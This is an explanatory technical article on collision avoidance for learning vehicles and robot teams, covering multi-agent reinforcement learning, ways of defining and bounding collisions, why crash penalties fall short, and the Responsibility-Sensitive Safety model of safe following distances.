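# Collision avoidance as a safety requirement for learning vehicles and robot teams

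## What does it mean to require that learning agents never collide?

Collision avoidance is the requirement that moving agents in a shared space stay clear of one another. An agent is any car, aircraft or robot that chooses its own actions, and a learning agent chooses them by a rule that comes from training instead of one an engineer wrote by hand. The requirement leaves open questions such as what counts as a collision and whether one collision in a million trips is acceptable, and engineers answer them differently in different settings. On roads, a self-driving car shares the space with human drivers whom its designers do not control. In airspace, vehicles move in three dimensions, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air to let another pass. In a warehouse, one operator usually runs the whole fleet, and the robots keep receiving new destinations.

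### Two robots in a corridor

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) contains a small example that introduces most of the vocabulary. A corridor has six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. A blue robot stands in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. At each time step, each robot moves one cell left, moves one cell right, or stays. A robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching either end of the corridor and −1 for colliding with the other robot. Rewards are numbers, and training adjusts a robot's behaviour so that it collects as much reward as possible over time.

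A robot's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The actions of all the robots at one step form the joint action, so (right, left) means that blue moves right while orange moves left. Two robots with three moves each have nine joint actions, and ten such robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The usual model for this is a Markov game, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce under its other name, stochastic game. It consists of

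- a set of agents, 1 to n, and a set S of states (in the corridor, pairs of positions);
- a set of actions Aⁱ for each agent i;
- a transition function P(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function Rⁱ(s, a, s′) for each agent;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Each agent i looks for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗRⁱ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the agents search for such policies by trial and error in a shared environment.

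P takes the *joint* action as its input. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, moving right is safe for blue only if orange moves right too. Blue can't guarantee its own safety by backing away either, because if orange keeps coming, blue reaches cell 1 after two steps and can't retreat any further. No single agent can enforce the safety of the whole, which Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) take as the defining difficulty of the multi-agent case in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

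Learning makes collision avoidance harder. Suppose that early in training the orange robot picks its moves at random, and the blue robot, moving right from cell 3, avoids a collision one time in three. Later orange has discovered the reward in cell 6 and moves right nine times in ten, so the same move by blue from the same cell now succeeds nine times in ten. Blue's environment has changed because orange behaves differently, even though the corridor is the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem, and according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Convergence proofs for a single learner assume an environment with fixed dynamics, so they do not carry over to agents that learn alongside each other. A measured collision rate may also no longer hold once orange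 has trained further.

Training each vehicle as if it were the only learner does not avoid the problem. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this single-vehicle view leads to self-centred and possibly aggressive strategies.

The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state, every agent's action and the other agents' policies. Once trained, each agent acts only on what it can observe itself. A typical version trains a "centralised critic", a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing, and uses its estimates to improve each agent's separate policy. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) compares this arrangement with two alternatives.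 Central control throughout lets every action depend on everyone's information, but the spaces of joint actions and observations grow exponentially with the number of agents. Fully separate learning assumes the least and needs no common training phase. Amato knows of no formal definition of centralised training with decentralised execution, so he includes any method that trains with information the agents will lack during execution.

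Blue may have seen orange's action during training, but in the real corridor it has to move without seeing what orange is about to do. Any safety rule that depends on the joint action therefore requires either communication between the agents or a reliable assumption about what the others will do.

### What counts as a collision

The simplest definition is a condition on the joint state. Agents i and j collide when the distance between their positions, ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖, falls below a minimum, d_min. For round robots 0.6 metres across, d_min must be at least 0.6 metres between centres, and a designer who distrusts the position sensors will set it higher. On a grid, the counterpart is two agents in the same cell. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019), which standardizes the terms for planning many agents' routes at once, calls this a vertex conflict.

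Checking the states one at a time misses collisions in which two robots swap cells. Suppose blue moves right from cell 3 to cell 4 while orange moves left from cell 4 to cell 3. They are a full cell apart in both states, but they must have driven through each other in between. If cells are one metre long and each move takes one second at constant speed, the distance between the robots' centres after t seconds is |1 − 2t| metres, which is zero at half a second.

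Stern and colleagues use the term "swapping conflict" for two agents trading places in one step, so that at step x + 1 agent i is where agent j was at step x, and agent j is where agent i was. To rule out such swaps, the definition has to cover two successive states, or a state together with a joint action.

Most search-based planners forbid swaps but allow "following", in which one agent enters the cell that another is leaving. Some other planners also forbid following, and some work on robots that hand over payloads permits swaps. In the corridor, (right, right) is a following move. It is harmless if both robots start at the same instant, but they collide if the orange one starts late.

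### Four ways to state the requirement

After defining a collision, we still have to decide how much of it is tolerable. A run is one sequence of steps from start to finish. Suppose agents following a joint policy crash, on average, in one run out of 1,000. In each such run, blue drives into orange, which is standing still, and the two stay jammed together for 50 steps until the run ends. Let both numerical limits be 0.01.

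| Requirement | Condition | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No run ever contains a collision | Every run that the joint policy can produce is free of collisions | Violated |
| The probability of a collision stays below a bound | P(collision at any step of a run) ≤ 0.01 | Met (0.001) |
| The expected number of collisions stays below a budget | E[steps in collision per run] ≤ 0.01 | Violated (50/1,000 = 0.05) |
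| The agent never causes a collision | No run contains a collision that the agent's own conduct brought about | Violated by blue, met by orange |

Whether the budget is met also depends on how collisions are counted. Counting one collision per crash instead of one per step lowers the expected number to 0.001, which is within the limit.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give formal versions of the probability bound and the budget, and relate the two by an inequality:

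P(some step is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

At the same numerical limit, a policy that meets the budget for expected unsafe steps also meets the probability bound, because every unsafe run has at least one unsafe step. Researchers often use the budget as a stand-in because optimising a policy under the probability bound directly is difficult. The budget is a sum over steps, like the reward, so existing algorithms adapt to it easily. It is the usual choice in constrained training, which maximises reward subject to a limit on an expected cost. But a policy can meet the probability bound without meeting the budget, as in the example of the jammed robots, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to handle the probability bound separately.

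Many formulations discount the cost as well as the reward, so late collisions count for less, and satisfying the inequality no longer ensures that collisions are rare. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A policy that crashes at step 300 of every run, with each run ending there, would therefore satisfy a discounted budget of 0.05.

A learner described as "safe with high probability" can still exceed its cost limit in a single run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is a small number, the *expected* cost stays within its limit for every policy the learner selects. The probability concerns chance in the learning process.

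Requiring only that an agent never *cause* a collision is a different kind of demand, because it needs a theory of blame. This requirement comes from driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car with other cars close on all sides. Because it does not control the other drivers, nothing it does can ensure that none of them will hit it. They therefore aim for a car that is never part of the cause of an accident, under explicit rules about who is responsible for what. They also want rules that would prevent all accidents if *every* driver followed them.

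### Safety, liveness and robots that stand still

To state "no run ever contains a collision" precisely enough for a computer to check, many researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its formulas combine ordinary logic with a few operators about time:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
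- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before that.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): the same, except that ψ may never come, in which case φ holds forever.

Some authors write ○, □ and ◇ for the first three. Let d be blue's cell number minus orange's. The requirement for the corridor is then

G ¬( d = 0 ∨ (d = −1 ∧ blue moves right ∧ orange moves left) ∨ (d = 1 ∧ blue moves left ∧ orange moves right) ).

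The condition d = 0 covers two robots in one cell, and the other two conditions cover the swap. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a longer formula that also lists joint actions such as (stay, left) at d = −1. These actions put both robots in one cell a step later, where d = 0, so the shorter formula excludes the same runs. In the definition that Adalat and colleagues use, a joint policy satisfies an LTL formula only if every run it can produce satisfies the formula.

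This formula expresses a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as F (blue is in cell 6). Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. If a run violates a safety property, there is a definite point after which no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property has no such point, because the good thing could still happen after any finite stretch of the run. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" is the intersection of the safety property φ W ψ and the liveness property F ψ.

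In the corridor, requiring that collisions never happen is equivalent to requiring that they happen with probability zero. By the definition, any violation of the collision formula shows up within finitely many steps, and in a model with finitely many states, every finite sequence that can occur has positive probability. The two requirements can differ for liveness. A robot that moves on only when a coin lands heads could in principle wait forever, though the probability of that is zero.

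Robots that can stop will satisfy the collision formula if they start in different cells and never move. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), from the newsletter Computer Things, generalizes this to the claim that a system which does nothing satisfies all safety properties. That is slightly too strong, because the article also classes deadlines as safety properties, and an idle robot misses its deadlines. Trained agents do learn this kind of inaction. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for crashing, agents on two of their four grid maps learned to give up on reaching their targets.

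A milder failure is deadlock, where the agents stay safe but block one another and make no progress. If blue must instead reach cell 6 of the corridor and orange must reach cell 1, the robots meet in the middle and can stay there forever without violating the safety requirement. No policy can meet that requirement and achieve both goals, because robots that may not share a cell or swap places can never change their order, so blue must stay to the left of orange. A passing bay beside cell 3 would make both goals achievable, but the collision formula doesn't require either robot to use it.

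Deadlock has a stricter sense in computer science, where it means that no part of the system can do anything at all. Alpern and Schneider therefore classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property and progress as a liveness property. Two robots that shuffle back and forth in front of each other would not be deadlocked in this sense, even if they never delivered anything.

The formula, the probability bound and the budget each define acceptable behaviour, but a separate mechanism has to enforce them. A shield, for instance, checks each joint action as the robots run and replaces the dangerous ones, while constrained training tries to build the limit into the policy beforehand. The simplest mechanism is the one already present in the corridor, a reward of −1 for each crash. This penalty discourages collisions but does not limit them. With no discounting, a policy that crashes once on its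 way to a reward of 10 still nets 9, which is more than the zero earned by a policy that stays put.

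## Why is a penalty for crashing not enough?

If the penalty for crashing is too small, a policy can crash and still earn a high total reward. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) worked out how large the penalty would have to be to prevent this, and concluded that a penalty that large would make learning impractical. They proposed removing collision avoidance from the learned part of the car instead.

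### How large the penalty has to be

Their example is a car that learns to overtake. A run that ends in an accident has a return (the sum of its rewards) of −r. Every other run has a return between −1 and 1, high if the car overtakes smoothly and low if it stays stuck in its lane. If a policy crashes with probability p, accidents contribute −pr to its expected return.

Compare a reckless policy that crashes with probability p with a timid policy that never crashes. At best, all the other runs of the reckless policy return 1, so its expected return is (1 − p) − pr. At worst, the timid policy earns −1. Training is certain to favour the timid policy only if

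(1 − p) − pr < −1, or r > 2/p − 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the condition more loosely, as r ≫ 1/p, where r is the penalty for a crash and p is the probability of one. To rule out policies that crash once in 10,000 runs, r has to be about 20,000. They want p to be closer to 10⁻⁹, which would require an r in the billions.

Researchers have mostly used far smaller penalties. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. For each one, they calculated the returns of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher return.

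Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If a completed trip is worth 1, a parked car 0 and a crash −r, the break-even crash probability q solves (1 − q) − qr = 0, so q = 1/(1 + r). A penalty of 99 therefore tolerates a crash on one trip in 100. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

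### Learning from an enormous penalty

Raising r makes the returns wildly uneven. The variance of the return R, which measures its spread, is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term, and E[R] is never further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

For small p and r of at least 1/p, the right-hand side is approximately pr². This is Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper.

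If the probability of a crash is p = 10⁻⁴ and the penalty is r = 10⁵, the expected penalty is pr = 10, well above anything the car could gain by overtaking. The variance of the return is at least 10⁶ − 11² ≈ 999,900, and the standard deviation is about 1,000. Without crashes, returns lie between −1 and 1, so their variance is at most 1.

Suppose the learning algorithm estimates the expected return from batches of 1,000 runs. About nine batches in ten contain no crash, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, and their averages lie between −1 and 1. A batch with one crash averages about −100. The true expected return is about −10, which is far from the average of any batch. The algorithm needs 100 million runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1, compared with 100 runs if the variance of the return were 1.

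The algorithm has to estimate more than the expected return. The paper uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network in the direction that raises the expected return. After a run of T steps, the estimate of that direction is

R · Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t. The sum points towards parameters that make the run's actions more probable, and the return R scales it. Averaged over many runs, the estimate is correct even if the other drivers' behaviour depends on more than the current state, because the terms that describe their behaviour do not contain θ and drop out of the derivative. This suited the authors, who doubted that human drivers fit the standard model. But R multiplies the whole expression, so one crash in 10,000 runs swamps everything else the algorithm has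 learned, and each extra step adds noise of its own.

A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each run's return R, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They add that if a run crashes with probability p, a learner sees its first crash only after 1/p runs on average, so any algorithm that learns from sampled runs needs at least that many.

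Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, generalize the variance argument. They divide the training data into rare critical events and ordinary driving. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, an algorithm can drop it without changing the expected gradient. If the size of a gradient term also does not depend on whether the event is critical, dropping ordinary driving cuts the variance by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the probability of a critical event. For p = 10⁻⁴, that is a factor of at least 10,000.

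This weakens the 2016 claim that only a new architecture can help. The minimum of 1/p runs applies when crashes occur at their natural frequency, but a simulator can stage dangerous situations as often as its programmers want. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company now does this itself, with a training simulator that injects rare, high-risk scenarios "at high density". Someone still has to know which situations to stage, and Liu and Feng concede that defining and identifying the critical events is hard. The first assumption also fits the overtaking example badly, because the car learns to overtake from the crash-free runs.

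Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, make a related argument about cars that learn by imitating recorded driving. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) analyses a small neural network that trains on many rare situations and one common one, in which two responses are equally correct. Over N training steps, the useful signal about a rare situation of probability p grows as pN, while the noise from the common one grows as √N. The network therefore needs a number of steps proportional to 1/p², so a situation ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much training. The model has no crash penalty, so the result does not confirm Lemma 3, but it suggests that rare dangers are also hard to learn about by imitation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a commercial stake in that conclusion, since Mobileye sells the alternative.

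### Turning up the penalty on a grid

Penalties can fail even where crashes are common. Before testing their shields, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues varied the penalty for a collision on four small grid maps called ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. On each map, two agents had to travel from their starting cells to their targets. In the standard version, an agent lost 1 point for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and it gained 100 for reaching its target. The researchers trained the agents for 1,000 episodes, evaluated them over ten more, and averaged the results of ten independent runs.

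The study compared two learning algorithms. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores what the other agent is doing. In CQ-learning, an agent normally acts on its own information but considers the other agent in situations where it has detected a conflict.

With independent Q-learning, raising the collision cost did not reliably remove collisions, and the agents took longer to reach their targets. MIT and SUNY were the two maps on which they gave up altogether. With CQ-learning, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low cost, but some remained. (Shields brought the count to zero on all four maps.)

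Giving up can be the correct response to a high collision penalty. If an agent currently collides on one trip in ten and the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty per trip is 100, which cancels the whole reward for arriving. But an agent that stays away from the other agent never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem for cars, and suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

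The experiment is small, and its results depended heavily on the algorithm. At the standard penalty of 30, independent Q-learning produced 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map and CQ-learning produced 0.3. (The 72.6 is probably the total for ten episodes, because that many collisions in one episode would have pushed the average reward far below the actual figure of about −160.) CQ-learning did far better with the same penalty, so many of the collisions on that map must have happened because agents ignored each other. Independent Q-learning had no collisions on the MIT map.

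The evaluation also kept 5% random exploration. Two agents choose 40 actions over a 20-step episode, so the probability that at least one action is random is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. A random action could cause a collision even if the policy never chooses to collide. The evaluation is therefore a fair test of whether agents are safe while they learn, which is what a shield is for, but it is weaker evidence of how they would behave without exploration. The experiment also does not test the variance argument, because collisions on these grids were frequent. It does show that increasing the penalty can spoil performance on the task before it eliminates collisions.

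Simulated traffic provides some evidence as well. *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (2026) compares three versions of a standard multi-agent algorithm: one with no special treatment of safety, one with dense penalties for danger, and one with a module that looks ahead and prevents catastrophic failures. Adding the penalties made training steadier, but the version with penalties learned more slowly than the one with the safety module and levelled off at a lower reward, possibly because the penalties also discouraged efficient driving.

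### Small penalties and few crashes

Some simulated cars crash very rarely after training with penalties far smaller than 1/p. Gigaflow, a system in which cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, reached more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) attempts to reproduce part of Gigaflow and follows its reward design. In that paper, the penalty for hitting another vehicle is C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1. At 16 m/s the penalty is at most 2.6, while each waypoint along the route earns 0.25. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a collision penalty of 0.75 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

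Results like Gigaflow's are consistent with the 2016 argument, in which the penalty must exceed 1/p only where crashing brings some benefit. If careful driving earns as much reward as reckless driving, any penalty will favour careful driving. A crash can also reduce the car's total reward apart from the penalty. In the reproduction, a collision ends the car's run whenever C is at least 0.5, so the car loses all the rewards it would have collected later.

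A small penalty does not ensure that training removes the last few crashes. With a penalty of 2.6 and one crash per million trips, crashes lower the expected return by 0.0000026 per trip. If the habit that causes those crashes also saves the car a fraction of a second on each trip, it could easily add more than that to the return, and training would then keep it.

A penalty also applies only to the event it is programmed to detect. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected happened this way. Replacing the penalty with a strict ban on crossing the same line would have left the same gap.

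### Desires and hard constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' alternative divides the driving policy in two. A learned part looks at the traffic and outputs "desires", and an unlearned planner turns the desires into a trajectory. The desires consist of

- a target speed, between zero and a maximum;
- a lateral position, from 1 to 4 in steps of a half, where whole numbers are lane centres and halves are lane boundaries;
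- a label for each other car: give way to it, take way from it, or keep an offset from it.

The planner considers trajectories of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and penalises each one for departing from the desires. The speed penalty, for instance, adds up the squared differences between the target and actual speeds along the trajectory. For a car labelled "give way", the planner finds where the two paths cross and penalises its own car for arriving there less than half a second after the other. If the other car is due after 0.6 seconds and its own after 0.8, the gap is 0.3 seconds too short and the penalty is 0.3. "Take way" reverses the order. For "offset", the planner penalises trajectories that come close to the other car's.

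The planner can trade these penalties off against one another, but it must satisfy the hard constraints. It rejects any trajectory that leaves the roadway or comes close to a point on another car's predicted trajectory at nearly the time that car would be there. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one with the lowest total penalty.

A badly trained policy can choose a dangerous manoeuvre, such as taking the right of way from a lorry that isn't slowing down, but the planner will reject it if the resulting trajectory breaks a constraint. If the constraints do prevent accidents, training no longer requires the −r penalty for crashes. Returns then stay between −1 and 1, and in the numerical example their variance drops from about a million to at most 1.

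### The double merge

The design was tested on a "double merge", where two streams of cars, one from the left and one from the right, flow into a shared stretch of road and separate again at its end. Some cars have to cross to the other side before then, and a car that fails to merge in time leaves on the wrong road. In dense traffic, crossing requires some negotiation.

The length of a run adds noise to the gradient, as accidents do. A car starts preparing 300 metres before the 100-metre merge area. At 16 m/s it covers the 400 metres in 25 seconds, which is about 250 steps at ten decisions per second. The car also has many desires to choose from. With five other cars nearby and three possible labels for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to label them. Combined with seven lateral positions, that gives 1,701 combinations, not counting the choice of speed.

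An "option graph", meant to reduce both numbers, arranges the decisions like a flow chart with a small learned policy at each branch. The car first determines whether it is approaching the merge area or already in it, then decides whether to change lanes. If it decides to move from lane 2 to lane 3, it chooses between "go" (lateral position 3), "push" (2.5, on the lane marking, to make the others react) and "stay" (2). Next it decides whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Finally, it labels the other cars one at a time, using the same network for each.

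Each branch can now learn from much shorter runs. Once a car commits to a lane change, the next two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps, show whether it labelled the other cars sensibly. The car needs to make the larger decisions only about once a second, so 25 seconds becomes 25 decisions. In both cases, the effective horizon is about ten times shorter.

The policy first learned by imitating human drivers, then improved by self-play in a simulator. The simulated cars were split into groups A and B, and A's policy stayed fixed while B learned. Once B's learning had converged, the groups swapped roles, and this continued for ten rounds. Freezing one group at a time gives the learners a stable environment within each round, which eases the moving target problem, but it does not prepare them for other kinds of drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on planners that trained by self-play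 for 100 billion agent steps. Their collision rates were low among cars like themselves, but not in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver keeps a distance from the car in front.

### What the constraints leave open

The double merge produced videos but no crash figures. The authors call it a demonstration "rather than a reproducible experiment" because the simulator, the planner and part of the data were proprietary, and they left comparison with other methods to future work. The case for their design therefore rests on their argument, which depends on the hard constraints working as they claim.

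One weakness is that the planned trajectory lasts only a second. Sisask and colleagues give their simulated cars friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, which would limit braking to between 6.9 and 12.8 m/s². A car at 16 m/s then needs between 1.3 and 2.3 seconds to stop. If a stationary car blocks the lane 17 metres ahead, a trajectory at constant speed covers 16 metres and touches nothing, so it satisfies the constraints (leaving aside any extra clearance). But at the lowest friction the car needs 18.6 metres to stop, so by the time the planner detects a conflict, braking can no longer prevent the crash. A well-trained policy would have slowed down earlier, but then safety depends on the learned part of the system, which the design was meant to avoid. The paper also gives no fallback for when every available trajectory breaks a constraint.

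A longer plan would help with this but would depend even more on predictions. The planner avoids the positions where it expects other cars to be, so if one brakes or swerves unexpectedly, a trajectory that meets every constraint can still end in a collision.

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) tested constraints based on predictions more thoroughly in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*. Their car learned to turn at an intersection without signs, and could either wait or set off with one of three accelerations. A prediction module projected every other car forward at constant speed, with a margin of error that grew over time, until the end of the manoeuvre. It then removed any acceleration that might lead to an overlap from the learner's options. The researchers trained each network on 20,000 simulated trials and recorded no collisions.

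Their formal guarantee is much weaker than that record. With m other vehicles and a safety margin of κ standard deviations, they bound the probability that some vehicle leaves its predicted region by m/(2κ²). With their example value of κ = 7.6, the bound for one vehicle is just under 1%, far above 10⁻⁹. The bound holds only if the other drivers behave as they did in the data and none of them is adversarial. The simulated drivers also braked for the learning car, which must have prevented some collisions.

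Mobileye now trains its driving policy by large-scale self-play, but it still describes safety-critical control as the job of a separate fast system "governed by formal safety layers". The safety constraints changed much earlier, in 2017, when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which bases a car's safe distances on explicit assumptions about the worst behaviour that can reasonably be expected of other drivers.

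## What may a car assume about the other drivers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. A car boxed in on a motorway has no such action, and it could avoid being boxed in only by not driving. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires only that a car never cause a crash. It bases responsibility on the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires drivers to take reasonable care but not to prepare for everything that is physically possible.

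"Reasonable" is too vague for software. The paper's definition is meant to agree with human judgements of blame, let the car drive normally, and allow a proof that the car complies. These aims can conflict. If being careful meant never making another driver adjust, a car in dense traffic could never change lanes, because no gap would be large enough.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

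1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The safe following distance

Suppose two cars drive in the same direction on a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. The rear car's distance is safe if it can still stop in time. With [x]₊ standing for the larger of x and 0, the minimum safe distance is

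d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max) ]₊

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car accelerates during the response time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply after that;
- b_max is the most braking the front car will apply.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward as it stops.

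Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 + 0.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before braking, then needs 31²/8 ≈ 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16 ≈ 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 79 metres.

The table shows what happens under other assumptions. The last column gives the traffic one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this distance.

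| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s | 1,280 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s | 2,450 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit (stops instantly) | 135 m | 4.5 s | 770 |

Assuming better brakes halves the distance and nearly doubles the capacity of the lane, but the assumption has to be true. If the rear car keeps 39 metres and then manages only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 18 m/s. To be protected even if the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car needs 135 metres of empty road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness and argue that regulators should choose the values to assume.

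Their 2016 planner, which looked only one second ahead, could let a car at 16 m/s come within 17 metres of a stationary one. With the first example's parameters, RSS requires 44 metres, because the distance has to cover the whole stop.

### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance between two cars is less than the safe distance. The moment this begins is the danger threshold, and from then on each car must make a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. When the distance is safe, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its normal limits, so *Slow Down, Move Over*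 (2023), a case study in formal verification, treats RSS as an envelope around the driving.

A proof by induction shows that a car following these rules never runs into the one in front. The proof divides the drive into stages that each begin at a safe distance, and shows that no collision can happen before the next stage begins.

The first stage begins when the rear car sets off, which it may do only at a safe distance. If the situation never becomes dangerous, there can't be a collision, because the distance must become unsafe before it reaches zero. If it does become dangerous, the rear car starts its proper response at the danger threshold, when the gap is still at the safe distance. The formula makes this distance just long enough for the rear car's response time and braking, however hard the front car brakes, up to b_max. The rear car therefore either gets back to a safe distance or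 stops without a collision. If it gets back to a safe distance, the next stage begins at once, and if it stops, the next stage begins when it is allowed to drive off again.

At every moment, the car only needs room for one emergency stop, so it never has to predict what the other drivers will do over the next minute. The proof covers drives of any length.

When there are more than two cars, RSS handles each neighbour separately. Every proper response puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration. If the limit is −4 m/s² for the car in front and +2 m/s² for another neighbour, the car keeps to −4, which satisfies both. Hard enough braking satisfies any number of upper limits. The only lower limit is that the car may not brake harder than b_max, because the cars behind it rely on that. This causes no conflict as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. With ten neighbours, the car makes ten calculations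 and never has to consider combinations of their actions.

This depends on the choice of rules. If a front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. Resolving that contradiction would require considering all the vehicles together.

### Lane changes, junctions and hidden cars

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The formula assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways, and it adds a small margin μ because no car drives in a perfectly straight line. Suppose a car drifts at 0.5 m/s towards a neighbour that is driving straight. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of at least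 0.4 m/s², the safe sideways distance is 0.76 metres plus μ.

A situation is dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances between two cars are both unsafe, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. Two cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts too close to the other, both must stop moving sideways. If a car gets too close behind another in the same lane, the rear car must brake.

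At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. As long as it can stop, cars on the main road may drive normally. A car with priority must still avoid a collision when it can. If a driver who ran a red light is stuck in the junction, an approaching car with a green light must brake if it has enough room to stop. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when a car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision.

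A car also needs to make assumptions about what it can't see. A car pulling out beside a building can't rule out a hidden car approaching at 300 km/h, and if it had to allow for one, it could never pull out. RSS lets it assume a limit on the hidden car's speed. It may also assume that hidden road users have not broken the rules among themselves. Suppose a yellow car follows a red car on a motorway, and the red car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary car. To be sure of avoiding a crash, the yellow car would always need room to stop completely, which takes about 45 metres at 30 m/s even with very strong braking of 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. The yellow car may instead assume that the red car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

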